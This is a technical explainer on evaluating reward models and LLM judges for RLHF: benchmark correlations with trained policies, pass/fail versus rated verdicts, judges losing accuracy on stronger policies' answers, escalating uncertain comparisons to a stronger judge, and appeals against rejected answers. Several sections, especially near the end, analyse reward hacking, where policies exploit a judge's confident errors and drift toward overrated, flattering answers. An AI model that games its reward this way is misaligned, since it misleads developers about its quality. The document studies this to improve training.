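Training a policy on every candidate judge is too expensive for most developers, so most choose a judge by its benchmark score, which measures how well it ranks a fixed set of answers. These scores predict fairly well how a judge will do at picking the best of several answers, but they predict the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The format of an LLM judge's verdicts can also change the trained policy, sometimes without making the judge more accurate.

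### What a reward model benchmark measures

A benchmark item consists of a prompt and two or more answers, one of them clearly better. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France? Answer without the letter u." One answer is "Paris." The other is "It's Paris, a beautiful city!", which is friendlier but breaks the rule. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the first answer higher, and its benchmark score is the share of items it gets right.

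*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts that test factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25% rather than the 50% it would earn with one wrong answer. About 70% of the prompts come from real users' chats, and none appears in 20 common tests of language models. Shared prompts alone could make a benchmark's scores correlate with the trained policy's test results.

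Accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, but one part of RewardBench 2 takes them into account. For example, the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. A reward model does best if it scores all of them above every wrong answer, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Otherwise, training might push the policy harder from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green".

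Researchers often report progress on judges in benchmark points. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, tracked their judges' accuracy on RM-Bench during training and reported gains of 2 to 9 points over the usual method in subjective categories. Testing whether such gains carry over to policies requires training policies with the judges.

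### Correlations with trained policies

Researchers usually test this by training copies of one starting policy, each with a different reward model, and correlating the results with the reward models' benchmark scores. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that judging reward models this way is expensive and noisy, and that the result may depend on the training algorithm, the network and the amount of compute. Because of the expense, these tests compare only a small number of reward models.

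In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They trained one policy on each reward model, using PPO without a KL penalty. Each reward model served as the gold judge for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how often the two models agreed on answer pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. They also took the gain in gold score of the policy trained on the non-gold model and divided it by the gain from training on the gold judge directly.

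The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.61 for PPO and 0.75 for best-of-n sampling. When Wen and colleagues picked the most accurate of the nine reward models each time, its PPO policy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52. Always picking the best policy would give 1, and picking at random would give 0.31. Accuracy is useful for choosing a judge, but the most accurate judge is often not the best one. The 90 pairings come from only ten reward models, which differed mainly in random label noise, whereas real reward models have different biases.

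Accuracy would be enough if a judge's score were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. If such a judge ranks a share *a* of pairs correctly, the share of any rise in its score that reflects a real improvement is

$$\cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big)$$

This gives 21% for an accuracy of 65%, 50% for 75% and 90% for 90%. Wen and colleagues plotted the same relationship numerically and found reward models that didn't follow it. With one gold judge, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stricter, but with another it fell for nearly all the training judges, even though some were about as accurate as those in the first case.

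*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the outcome with human votes rather than a gold judge. The researchers had nine public reward models rank answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained a copy of that model on each set of rankings. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. The trained models scored between 1172 and 1216, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original model's 1178, but within the margin of error.

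The best predictor of these scores was a reward model's accuracy on a separate set of human votes. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' scores. With only nine policies, the standard 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, so chance probably inflated the highest correlation. The negative correlation is weak evidence against RewardBench because they had chosen reward models that already did well on it, so the models' RewardBench scores varied little.

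They also trained with DPO on answers sampled from the starting model, so the policies could not find and exploit a reward model's errors during training. A reward model's results in its weakest categories still predicted the outcome better than its average result did.

In the largest comparison, Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling by having 113 reward models each pick from 16 answers per prompt. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked on seven benchmarks. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with better benchmark scores had better best-of-n results in mathematics and code.

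Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with PPO on each of 17 of the reward models. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about equally good ones. Training with these reward models raised the policy's average on nine benchmarks from 54.1 to around 60, about what DPO reached on the same preference data.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They came from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy did, or their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theorem that no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model rather than use the finished reward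 model.

| Experiment | Reward models | Best-of-n | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 0.75 | 0.61 (10 policies, PPO) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Not tested | 0.77 (9 policies, DPO) |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | 0.87 | Levels off (17 policies, PPO) |

The levelling off may be partly due to how Malik and colleagues measured the outcome. They reported each run's best checkpoint, so a reward model that improved the policy and later made it worse could look as good as one that never made it worse.

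The results of best-of-n sampling are easier to predict than those of reinforcement learning because best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged and uses only the order of the scores. Selecting the best of 16 answers also limits the KL divergence from the original policy to at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, and its results also depend on reward variance, which a ranking benchmark does not measure.

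### Pass or fail, or a rating from 0 to 10

With an LLM judge, developers also choose how it delivers its verdicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared several formats on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, and the reward for an answer was

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k and is negative if the criterion describes a fault. In the pass/fail format, z_k is 1 if the answer fits the criterion and 0 if it does not. In the rating format, the judge gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 10.

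They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B. In the standard format, it checked one criterion per call and wrote a critique before giving a pass/fail verdict. The larger GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on two medical and two scientific test sets. Two policies, two judges and four test sets give 16 comparisons for each change of format.

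Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that ratings produce fewer tied rewards. With five equally weighted criteria, pass/fail verdicts allow six different rewards, while whole-number ratings allow 51.

In their example, six of eight answers receive a reward of 0.8, the seventh receives 0.6 and the last receives 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. GRPO would give each of the top six answers an advantage of 0.47, the seventh −0.28 and the last −2.56. This trains the policy to avoid the last answer, but not to prefer any of the top six over the others.

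In the standard format, 26–38% of answer pairs were tied, and in 3–8% of groups all eight rewards were equal, so the policy learned nothing from them. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, but did not consistently improve the judge's accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues measured against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings lowered accuracy in all four combinations, yet they produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons.

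That contrast is less striking than it appears, because the two accuracy figures use different scales. A pass/fail verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating that is one point off still counts as 90% correct. A rating judge that is always two points off and a pass/fail judge that is wrong on one verdict in five would both have an accuracy of 80%.

The gain from ratings is also small, averaging 0.7 points on a 100-point scale across the 16 comparisons. The difference between the two means exceeds the sum of their standard deviations in only five comparisons, four of which favour ratings. If neither format were better, ratings would still win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons 23% of the time. The seven wins out of eight with GPT-OSS-20B are stronger evidence, although pairs of tests share a trained policy and so are not independent. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings won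 three of four comparisons.

The next table compares each change with the standard format. The averages come from the test scores that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Change of format | Better policy, out of 16 | Average change, Qwen2.5-3B judge | Average change, GPT-OSS-20B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | 10 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Verdict first, then critique | 12 (2 ties) | +1.8 | about 0 |
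| Verdict without critique | 8 (1 tie) | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| All criteria in one call | 6 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

### Critiques and batches

Putting the verdict before the critique helped the 3-billion-parameter judge in all eight comparisons but made almost no difference on average for the larger judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it. That could explain why verdict-first did better than critique-first, but not why it also did better than the verdict alone. A language model writes its output in order, so a critique that follows the verdict can't affect it. Up to the verdict, the verdict-first and verdict-only formats differ only in the wording of their instructions, which suggests that this wording also affects the verdicts.

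Since a critique written after the verdict cannot change it, a developer could stop the judge after the verdict and get the same reward with far fewer tokens. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues' results on reasoning judges, because they trained their judges to reason at length, whereas Zhang and colleagues only changed the instructions given to ready-made models.

The results for critiques also cast doubt on the idea that ratings helped mainly by reducing ties. With the smaller judge, putting the verdict first led to more ties in all four combinations of policy and subject, yet it produced better policies. In one combination with GPT-OSS-20B, leaving out the critique raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69%, and 39% of groups had eight equal rewards, but the policy's scores on the two medical tests hardly changed. The tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run, so later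 training may have differed, but removing ties does not seem to guarantee a better policy. With the weaker judge, some of the finer distinctions that ratings introduce may be noise.

Judging all of a rubric's criteria in one call is much cheaper than judging each one separately. With ten criteria and eight answers, it takes eight calls instead of 80. However, judging them together lowered accuracy in seven of eight combinations. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria at the start and in the middle of the list.

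With batching, the smaller judge's share of tied pairs on science questions rose from 33% to 57% with one policy and from 26% to 64% with the other, and three of the four test scores fell. GPT-OSS-20B was less affected, losing 0.4 points on average, which may be acceptable given how many fewer calls batching requires. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, batching gave better results in two comparisons and worse results in two.

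The same experiments suggest that a judge may be more useful for choosing among a model's answers than these small differences in training imply. Zhang and colleagues froze the policy and let GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B choose among several of its answers. On average, the chosen answer scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer with four to choose from, and 17.2 points higher with 40. However, these judges had the question's rubric, and a developer would have to pay for the extra answers every time someone used the model.

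### The policy's answers change during training

A fixed test can also mislead because it measures the judge on answers that the policy may no longer give. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well judges assess answers from models of different ability. It used 14 open models and GPT-4o both to solve problems and to judge solutions. The judge had no reference answer and wrote out its reasoning before marking a solution correct or incorrect.

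This study is the source of Gupta and Joshi's example, in which a verifier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, was checking mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions that a judge rejects, fell in a similar way for nearly all judges and in all three subjects Zhou and colleagues tested. They calculated the rate only on problems where every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so weaker and stronger models were compared on the same problems.

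They found that weaker models' solutions more often contained visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to notice. Judges still accepted most correct solutions, and slightly more of those from stronger models.

A judge's overall accuracy can hide this loss. Suppose a policy improves from 30% right answers to 80%, and the judge's true negative rate falls from 0.68 to 0.17 while it continues to pass 95% of right answers:

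| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 32% | 83% |
| Judge's accuracy | 76% | 79% |
| Youden index, J | 0.63 | 0.12 |

Accuracy rises slightly because the policy makes fewer mistakes, but the judge now catches few of those that remain. Before GRPO rescales it, the training signal that separates right from wrong answers is a fifth as strong as it was.

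A more expensive judge may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter solutions, and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank when stronger models wrote the solutions. It also shrank on the easiest problems, where both judges recognised correct solutions, and on the hardest, where neither was reliable. Judges often checked a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. On hard problems, 39% of wrongly rejected solutions involved a mistake in the judge's own answer.

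These experiments compared different models rather than tracking one policy during training. A single run may change a policy less than the step from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one, so the judge could lose less accuracy than it did here. It could also lose more, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever errors the judge accepts, and none of these models had trained against this judge.

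Some evidence comes from training itself. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for individual reasoning steps that became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on. They also cite a policy trained on another such reward model, which lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers. For judges that compare answers with a reference, they regard loss of accuracy during training as a hypothesis that still needs direct measurement.

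Testing a judge on the starting policy's own answers does not fully solve this. When Wen and colleagues did so, the correlation with PPO results was 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for answers from three other models and 0.61 for RewardBench's original answers. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, and for best-of-n sampling, testing on the policy's own answers predicted results less well than testing on the original ones. Razin and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on the starting policy's answers does not fully predict early progress.

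The quality of the answers in the test mattered more. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared a very good answer with a middling one, and it predicted best-of-n results best when the test compared a middling answer with a poor one. This is probably because PPO moves the policy towards high-reward answers, so the judge needs to be accurate on those answers by the end of the run. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's false positives and false negatives on the policy's answers at the start and end of training.

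## Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A developer can use a reward model and an LLM judge in the same run. The reward model scores every comparison, and a rule decides which ones to *escalate*, or pass on to the LLM judge. This saves money if the rule selects comparisons that the reward model gets wrong and the LLM judge gets right. On one benchmark, escalating 44% of the comparisons achieved 69% of the accuracy gain available from escalating them all. There is less evidence that escalation produces better policies. A rule based on uncertainty also misses the errors that a reward model makes with high confidence.

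### The arithmetic of escalation

Suppose the cheap judge ranks 70% of pairs correctly and the strong judge 90%. If a developer escalates a random 30% of the pairs, accuracy rises by 30% of the difference, to 76%. For a random share *s*, the accuracy is

$$a_{\text{random}} = a_{\text{cheap}} + s\,(a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{cheap}})$$

This is a straight line from the cheap judge's accuracy to the strong judge's. A rule for choosing which pairs to send to the strong judge is useful only if its accuracy is above that line.

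A selective rule changes the verdicts only on the pairs it escalates. Let g_esc be the strong judge's lead in accuracy on those pairs, and g_kept its lead on the pairs that stay with the cheap judge. Then

$$a_{\text{selective}} = a_{\text{cheap}} + s\,g_{\text{esc}}$$

The overall difference between the judges is s·g_esc + (1−s)·g_kept. Putting this into the formula for random escalation and subtracting gives the benefit of choosing well:

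$$a_{\text{selective}} - a_{\text{random}} = s(1-s)\,(g_{\text{esc}} - g_{\text{kept}})$$

Selecting pairs to escalate therefore beats escalating at random only if the gap between the judges is unusually wide on the selected pairs. Finding pairs that the cheap judge often gets wrong isn't enough, because the strong judge may do no better on them. If people are evenly split over two answers, for example, each judge may agree with a given person only half the time. The benefit is also small when few pairs are escalated. If the gap is 20 points wider on the selected pairs than on the rest, selection adds about 1 point over random escalation at s = 5% and 5 points at s = 50%.

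Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied the same problem for ordinary classifiers. They found that escalating whenever the weaker model has low confidence often works well, even though this rule doesn't account for the stronger model's errors. Other rules can do much better when the stronger model is a specialist, when the labels are noisy, or when the data change after training. All three can occur in RLHF, because a reasoning judge may be much better at mathematics but no better at chat, people disagree about which answer is better, and the policy's answers change throughout the run.

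### How the uncertainty rule works

Xu and colleagues built an escalation rule into online RLHF. Their cheap judge is a pairwise reward model, which estimates the gap in reward between two answers. They made it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training for two passes over 6,766 pairs that people had compared. In a third pass they froze the weights and recorded which kinds of pairs the training data covered. For a new pair, the uncertainty is

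$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here φ is a list of 4,096 features computed from the reward model's internal representation of the pair. The matrix Σ is small in directions that many training pairs share and large in directions that few share, and λ is a constant set to 10. The value of u is close to 1 for a pair that resembles the training data and larger for a pair unlike anything in it. This method takes one run through the network, while the common alternative of comparing the outputs of several reward models takes several. Adding the uncertainty estimate lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.7% to 87.3% on RewardBench and from 68.7% to 68.0% on RM-Bench.

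The uncertainty u does not include human disagreement. If people are evenly split over a familiar kind of pair, the reward model estimates a gap near zero, but u stays low because the data cover such pairs well. Xu and colleagues leave these comparisons to the reward model, since a stronger judge can't settle a question on which people differ. A stronger judge may help where the reward model lacks data, so they use u alone to decide which comparisons to send to it. They also chose a pairwise reward model because two models that score single answers can agree on every comparison but differ by a harmless shift in their scores, which would look like uncertainty.

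The developer then sets an uncertainty threshold. DeepSeek-R1 judges only the comparisons above it, and the rest keep the reward model's estimated gap. DeepSeek-R1 reasons about both answers and declares a winner or a tie, which Xu and colleagues convert to a gap of 2, −2 or 0. A gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer's RLOO advantage is the average of its gaps, whichever model they came from.

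In the earlier example with answers A to D, the reward model overrated the flattering answer D, scoring it 1.0 against 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B and C. The RLOO advantages from those scores are +0.17 for A, −0.23 each for B and C, and +0.30 for D. Suppose only the comparison between A and D exceeds the threshold, and the strong judge prefers A. The gap between A and D (A's score minus D's) changes from −0.1 to 2. This raises A's advantage to +0.87 and lowers D's to −0.40, reversing the update for D. B and C keep their negative advantages because the reward model still ranks them below D. A wrong verdict from the strong judge would have just as much weight.

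### Accuracy and running time on benchmarks

Xu and colleagues compared their rule with random escalation of the same number of pairs. These are the results on RM-Bench, which has 11,943 comparisons:

| Share escalated | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random | Seconds, by uncertainty | Seconds, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 | 518 |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 632 | 625 |
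| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 | 1,093 |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 | 1,979 |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 | 2,615 |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 | 5,642 |

Escalating everything adds 20.1 points. The uncertainty rule gets 13.9 of them, or 69%, with 44% of the calls. Random escalation gets 9.1, or 45%, almost exactly what the straight line predicts. Working backwards through the formulas, DeepSeek-R1's lead was about 31 points on the escalated pairs and about 11 on the rest. (These are approximate because the benchmark's average gives four subjects equal weight, however many pairs each contains.)

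The same calculation for each step in the table shows little sign of diminishing returns up to that point. The gap is 30 to 35 points for each newly escalated batch, from the most uncertain 2% of pairs to the last batch before 44%. On RewardBench, where the reward model already scored 87.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.3%, escalating the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs achieved 86% of the possible gain, compared with 36% for random escalation.

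Comparing the rules at equal numbers of calls somewhat overstates the advantage of escalating by uncertainty, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons for longer about pairs unfamiliar to the reward model. With 44% of RM-Bench escalated, the uncertainty rule took 15% more time than random escalation. On RewardBench, escalating 24% of pairs by uncertainty took 540 seconds and reached 90.6% accuracy, while escalating 42.5% at random took 541 seconds and reached 89.1%. The uncertainty rule's lead was therefore 1.5 points at nearly equal time, compared with 2.5 points at equal numbers of calls. The times also depend on the hosting service, which accepted only 200 requests a minute.

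Uncertainty only weakly predicts error on individual pairs. Xu and colleagues report correlations with accuracy of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. Part of the rule's success may come from distinguishing between subjects. With 44% of RM-Bench escalated, accuracy rose by 24 points in both mathematics and code, by 6 in chat and by 1.5 in safety, where the two judges were about equally good. A much cruder rule that escalated all mathematics and coding pairs and no others would reach an average accuracy of about 85%, based on the published figures. Its cost would depend on how many such pairs there are.

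Sending only the uncertain comparisons to the strong judge can be more accurate than sending it all of them. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the reward model alone scored 95.8% and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 95.5%, but the mixture scored 98.3%. DeepSeek-R1 must have been less accurate than the reward model on the pairs that the rule left to the reward model.

The cost of escalation depends on which strong judge is used as well as on the share of comparisons escalated. On the hard part of RM-Bench, Xu and colleagues report 78.9% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and 74.4% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. A developer with a fixed budget might do better by escalating more comparisons to a cheaper reasoning judge, though Xu and colleagues did not train policies that way.

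### The policies trained with it

Xu and colleagues trained seven policies, each with 116,736 comparisons. For one policy, the reward model judged every pair. For three others, they sent a pair to the stronger judge when the reward model's uncertainty passed a threshold, and each policy had a different threshold. For the last three, they sent about as many pairs but chose them at random. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a grader prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench rates answers from 1 to 10.

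| Training judge | Share escalated | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Escalation by uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Escalation at random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
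| | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Sending the most uncertain 18% of comparisons to the stronger judge raised the Arena-Hard score from 28.1% to 29.8%, while sending the same number at random raised it to 28.5%. The confidence intervals extend about 2 points either side of each score, so neither difference is clear by itself. The better evidence is that choosing by uncertainty beat choosing at random at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. But the two benchmarks graded the same six policies, so these six results are not independent.

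Results on MT-Bench are mixed. The policy trained with 6.4% random escalation tied for the best average, but the other two trained with random escalation did worse than the one trained on the reward model alone. As uncertainty-based escalation increased, the score on the first turn of MT-Bench's two-turn conversations fell from 8.19 to 7.95, while the second-turn score rose from 6.98 to 7.40.

Two of the policies trained with random escalation also scored lower on Arena-Hard than the policy trained with no escalation, although the verdicts they trained on should have been more accurate. Chance could explain this. The fixed gap of 2 may also do some harm by discarding the margins between answers, and random escalation may not correct enough errors to make up for it.

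Xu and colleagues did not train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every comparison. Without that run, we can't tell what share of the possible improvement in the policy escalation achieved, though we can for benchmark accuracy. We also can't tell whether a perfect selection rule could have improved the policy much further. At 200 requests a minute, judging every comparison would have taken nearly ten hours at the least, compared with under two hours for the 21,363 they escalated. At the earlier estimate of 6 cents per verdict, escalating only those comparisons would reduce the cost from about $7,000 to about $1,300.

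GPT-4.1 graded Arena-Hard and GPT-4 Turbo graded the other two benchmarks, with no human evaluation. If these graders share biases with DeepSeek-R1, the scores overstate the benefit of escalation.

A threshold of 1.30 escalated 42–44% of the benchmark pairs but only 9% of the policy's pairs during training. The reward model and the policy both started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the prompts were general requests, so the policy's answers were probably more familiar to the reward model than the benchmarks' answers were. Xu and colleagues do not report how accurate either judge was on the policy's pairs, so the 31-point gap on escalated benchmark pairs may not apply in training.

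### Learning when a judge should reason

The weaker judge's uncertainty is only a proxy for what matters, the gap between the two judges. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce RACER, a method that trains a router to predict where that gap is. Their judges are Qwen3 models that can either answer directly or reason first, so the stronger judge is the same model with reasoning turned on. They ran both modes on 40,000 pairs with known preferences and recorded which mode was right and how many tokens each used. They then trained a small network to choose a mode based on the text of the prompt and the two answers.

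Reasoning helped most in mathematics and code, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It helped little on questions of knowledge and safety, and sometimes made the verdict worse by introducing considerations irrelevant to the request. A rule based only on the non-reasoning mode's uncertainty would still use reasoning on some of the knowledge and safety pairs.

RACER maximises accuracy while keeping the average cost below a budget. On data like its training set, it matched and often beat reasoning on every pair at roughly half the cost. Random routing fell on a nearly straight line between direct verdicts and reasoning, as expected. The results on three separate benchmarks were more modest. With a budget of four times the cost of direct verdicts, RACER's accuracy averaged 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% for the judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. This was 0.6 to 1.1 points above the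 best of three earlier routers, but RACER also cost more than that router for the smallest and largest judges.

Reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as a direct verdict on one dataset and 11.2 times as many on another, so a router trained on one kind of request can use too many tokens on another. To prevent this, RACER gives extra weight during training to pairs on which the router uses many tokens or is often wrong. When the test requests required more tokens than those in training, the version with extra weight on high-token pairs stayed within its budget but was less accurate.

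Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with RACER, and its router would face a harder shift in the data during online training. Reweighting prepares the router for a different mixture of the pairs it was trained on. It can't put weight on kinds of answers missing from that data, and a policy produces such answers when it develops a new way to earn reward. The router would also need fresh examples showing which mode is right about the policy's latest answers. A checker could supply these for mathematics, but the developer would have to buy more labels for open-ended requests.

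### Appeals against rejected answers

With a pass/fail verifier, the verdict can be used to choose which answers to escalate. A rule-based checker in mathematics rarely passes a wrong answer but often fails a right one in an unexpected format. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis in which 38% of the answers that such a checker rejected were correct. During training, they "appealed" a random 10% of rejected answers to a small language model, TinyV, which overturned the rejection if it judged the answer correct.

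Only rejected answers get an appeal, so the design cannot catch false positives, and Cai and colleagues assume that the checker makes almost none. Appeals can add some, though. Suppose the checker passes a share t of right answers and f of wrong ones, and the rechecking model passes a share a of the right answers it sees and b of the wrong ones. If every rejected answer gets an appeal, the Youden index becomes

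$$J_{\text{new}} = J + (1-t)\,a - (1-f)\,b$$

With t = 0.8, f = 0 and a = 0.9, the index rises from 0.80 to 0.88 if the rechecking model passes 10% of wrong answers, but falls to 0.73 if it passes 25%. The rechecking model has to be strict because it receives nearly all the wrong answers but few of the right ones. Cai and colleagues cite LLM verifiers that pass between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that begin with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

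Their training results fit this concern. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Rules only | TinyV only | Rules with appeals | Appeals with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

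Appeals alone beat the plain rules for only one of the four policies, by 0.4 points. Using TinyV as the only judge was worse than the rules for all four. For the first policy in the table, TinyV reviewed 8% of all answers on appeal and overturned 23% of those rejections, so only about 2% of the rewards changed.

The method in the last column uses appeals for another purpose, to estimate how many right answers the checker is failing. Since the appealed answers are a random sample, the estimate is the number of overturned rejections divided by the sampling rate. Cai and colleagues use it to adjust every update. If the checker fails 20% of right answers, each rejected answer gets a weight of −0.8 and each accepted one +0.2. This adjustment gave the best average for all four policies.

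It is unclear how much of that improvement comes from the estimated error rate. GRPO's normalisation within each group would cancel the correction, so the corrected runs omitted the normalisation and differ from the other runs in two ways. In a separate test with artificial errors, giving the method false negative rates between 10% and 30% when the true rate was 20% made little difference, so the estimate's accuracy may not matter much. The correction also assumes that the checker's errors do not depend on how an answer is written, and Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains if they do.

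### Errors the cheap judge makes confidently

An uncertainty rule can miss errors, as appeals do. If the reward model is wrong about a pair but has a low u, its verdict goes into the update unchecked. On the RM-Bench pairs that the rule kept, DeepSeek-R1 scored 11 points higher than the reward model, so the reward model was wrong and DeepSeek-R1 right on at least 11% of them. That is about 6% of all RM-Bench pairs, even though the rule escalated 44%.

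These missed errors are more common where style misleads the judge. RM-Bench sorts its comparisons by whether style favours the better answer (easy), neither answer (normal) or the worse one (hard). Escalating 44% of pairs by uncertainty achieved 94% of the possible gain on the easy part, 77% on the normal part and 60% on the hard part. Random escalation achieved only 42% on the hard part, so uncertainty helps there, but it still leaves the most errors among the hard pairs, which most resemble reward hacking.

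The way Xu and colleagues measure uncertainty probably contributes to this. The score u depends on how far a pair is from the training data in the reward model's representation. A polished but wrong answer may lie close to the polished, correct answers that people preferred in the training data, in which case u would be low. Their method includes a constraint that stops the network from mapping very different inputs to nearly the same place, but they apply it only in the last layer, and earlier layers may already have lost the difference between the correct and wrong answers.

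Even if the rule misses few errors at first, they could matter a lot in training, because the policy moves towards whatever still earns undeserved reward. In the earlier example with a neutral, a good and a bad answer, the bad answer had a starting probability of 1% and a true value of −1, but the judge scored it 3. We can split this bad answer into two, one that the rule escalates, with a starting probability of 0.9%, and one that it misses, with a starting probability of 0.1%. The strong judge corrects the escalated answer's score to −1, but the missed one keeps its score of 3.

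| KL strength β | True value, no escalation | True value, 90% of the bad answers escalated | True value, accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | −0.97 | −0.77 | 0.97 |

With moderate training, escalation works almost as well as an accurate judge. With a weaker KL penalty, the policy gives the overrated answer that escalation missed 88% of the time, which removes nearly all the benefit. Catching nine in ten of the overrated answers allows more training before the policy gets worse, but it still gets worse eventually.

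Xu and colleagues' experiment could not test whether escalation by uncertainty steers a policy towards the reward model's confident errors. Each run made one pass over the prompts, in about 76 batches. In the experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biased rubric judges. Xu and colleagues also do not report how u, or the reward model's accuracy on the comparisons it kept, changed during a run. The effect is therefore inferred, though it follows from the same selection that produces ordinary reward hacking.

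The closest measurements come from a question-answering system, not from training a policy by reinforcement learning. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had a small model solve mathematics problems, a verifier check each solution without seeing the reference answer, and a stronger model replace the solutions the verifier rejected. They call the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts its blind spot. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the blind spot grew from 12% for a student model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, and levelled off among the larger models. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared solutions from weaker and stronger models.

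On hard problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the verifier shrank the blind spot from 42% to about 5%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the solutions when only 39% were wrong, so the expensive model had to answer nearly half of the questions, which used up the savings.

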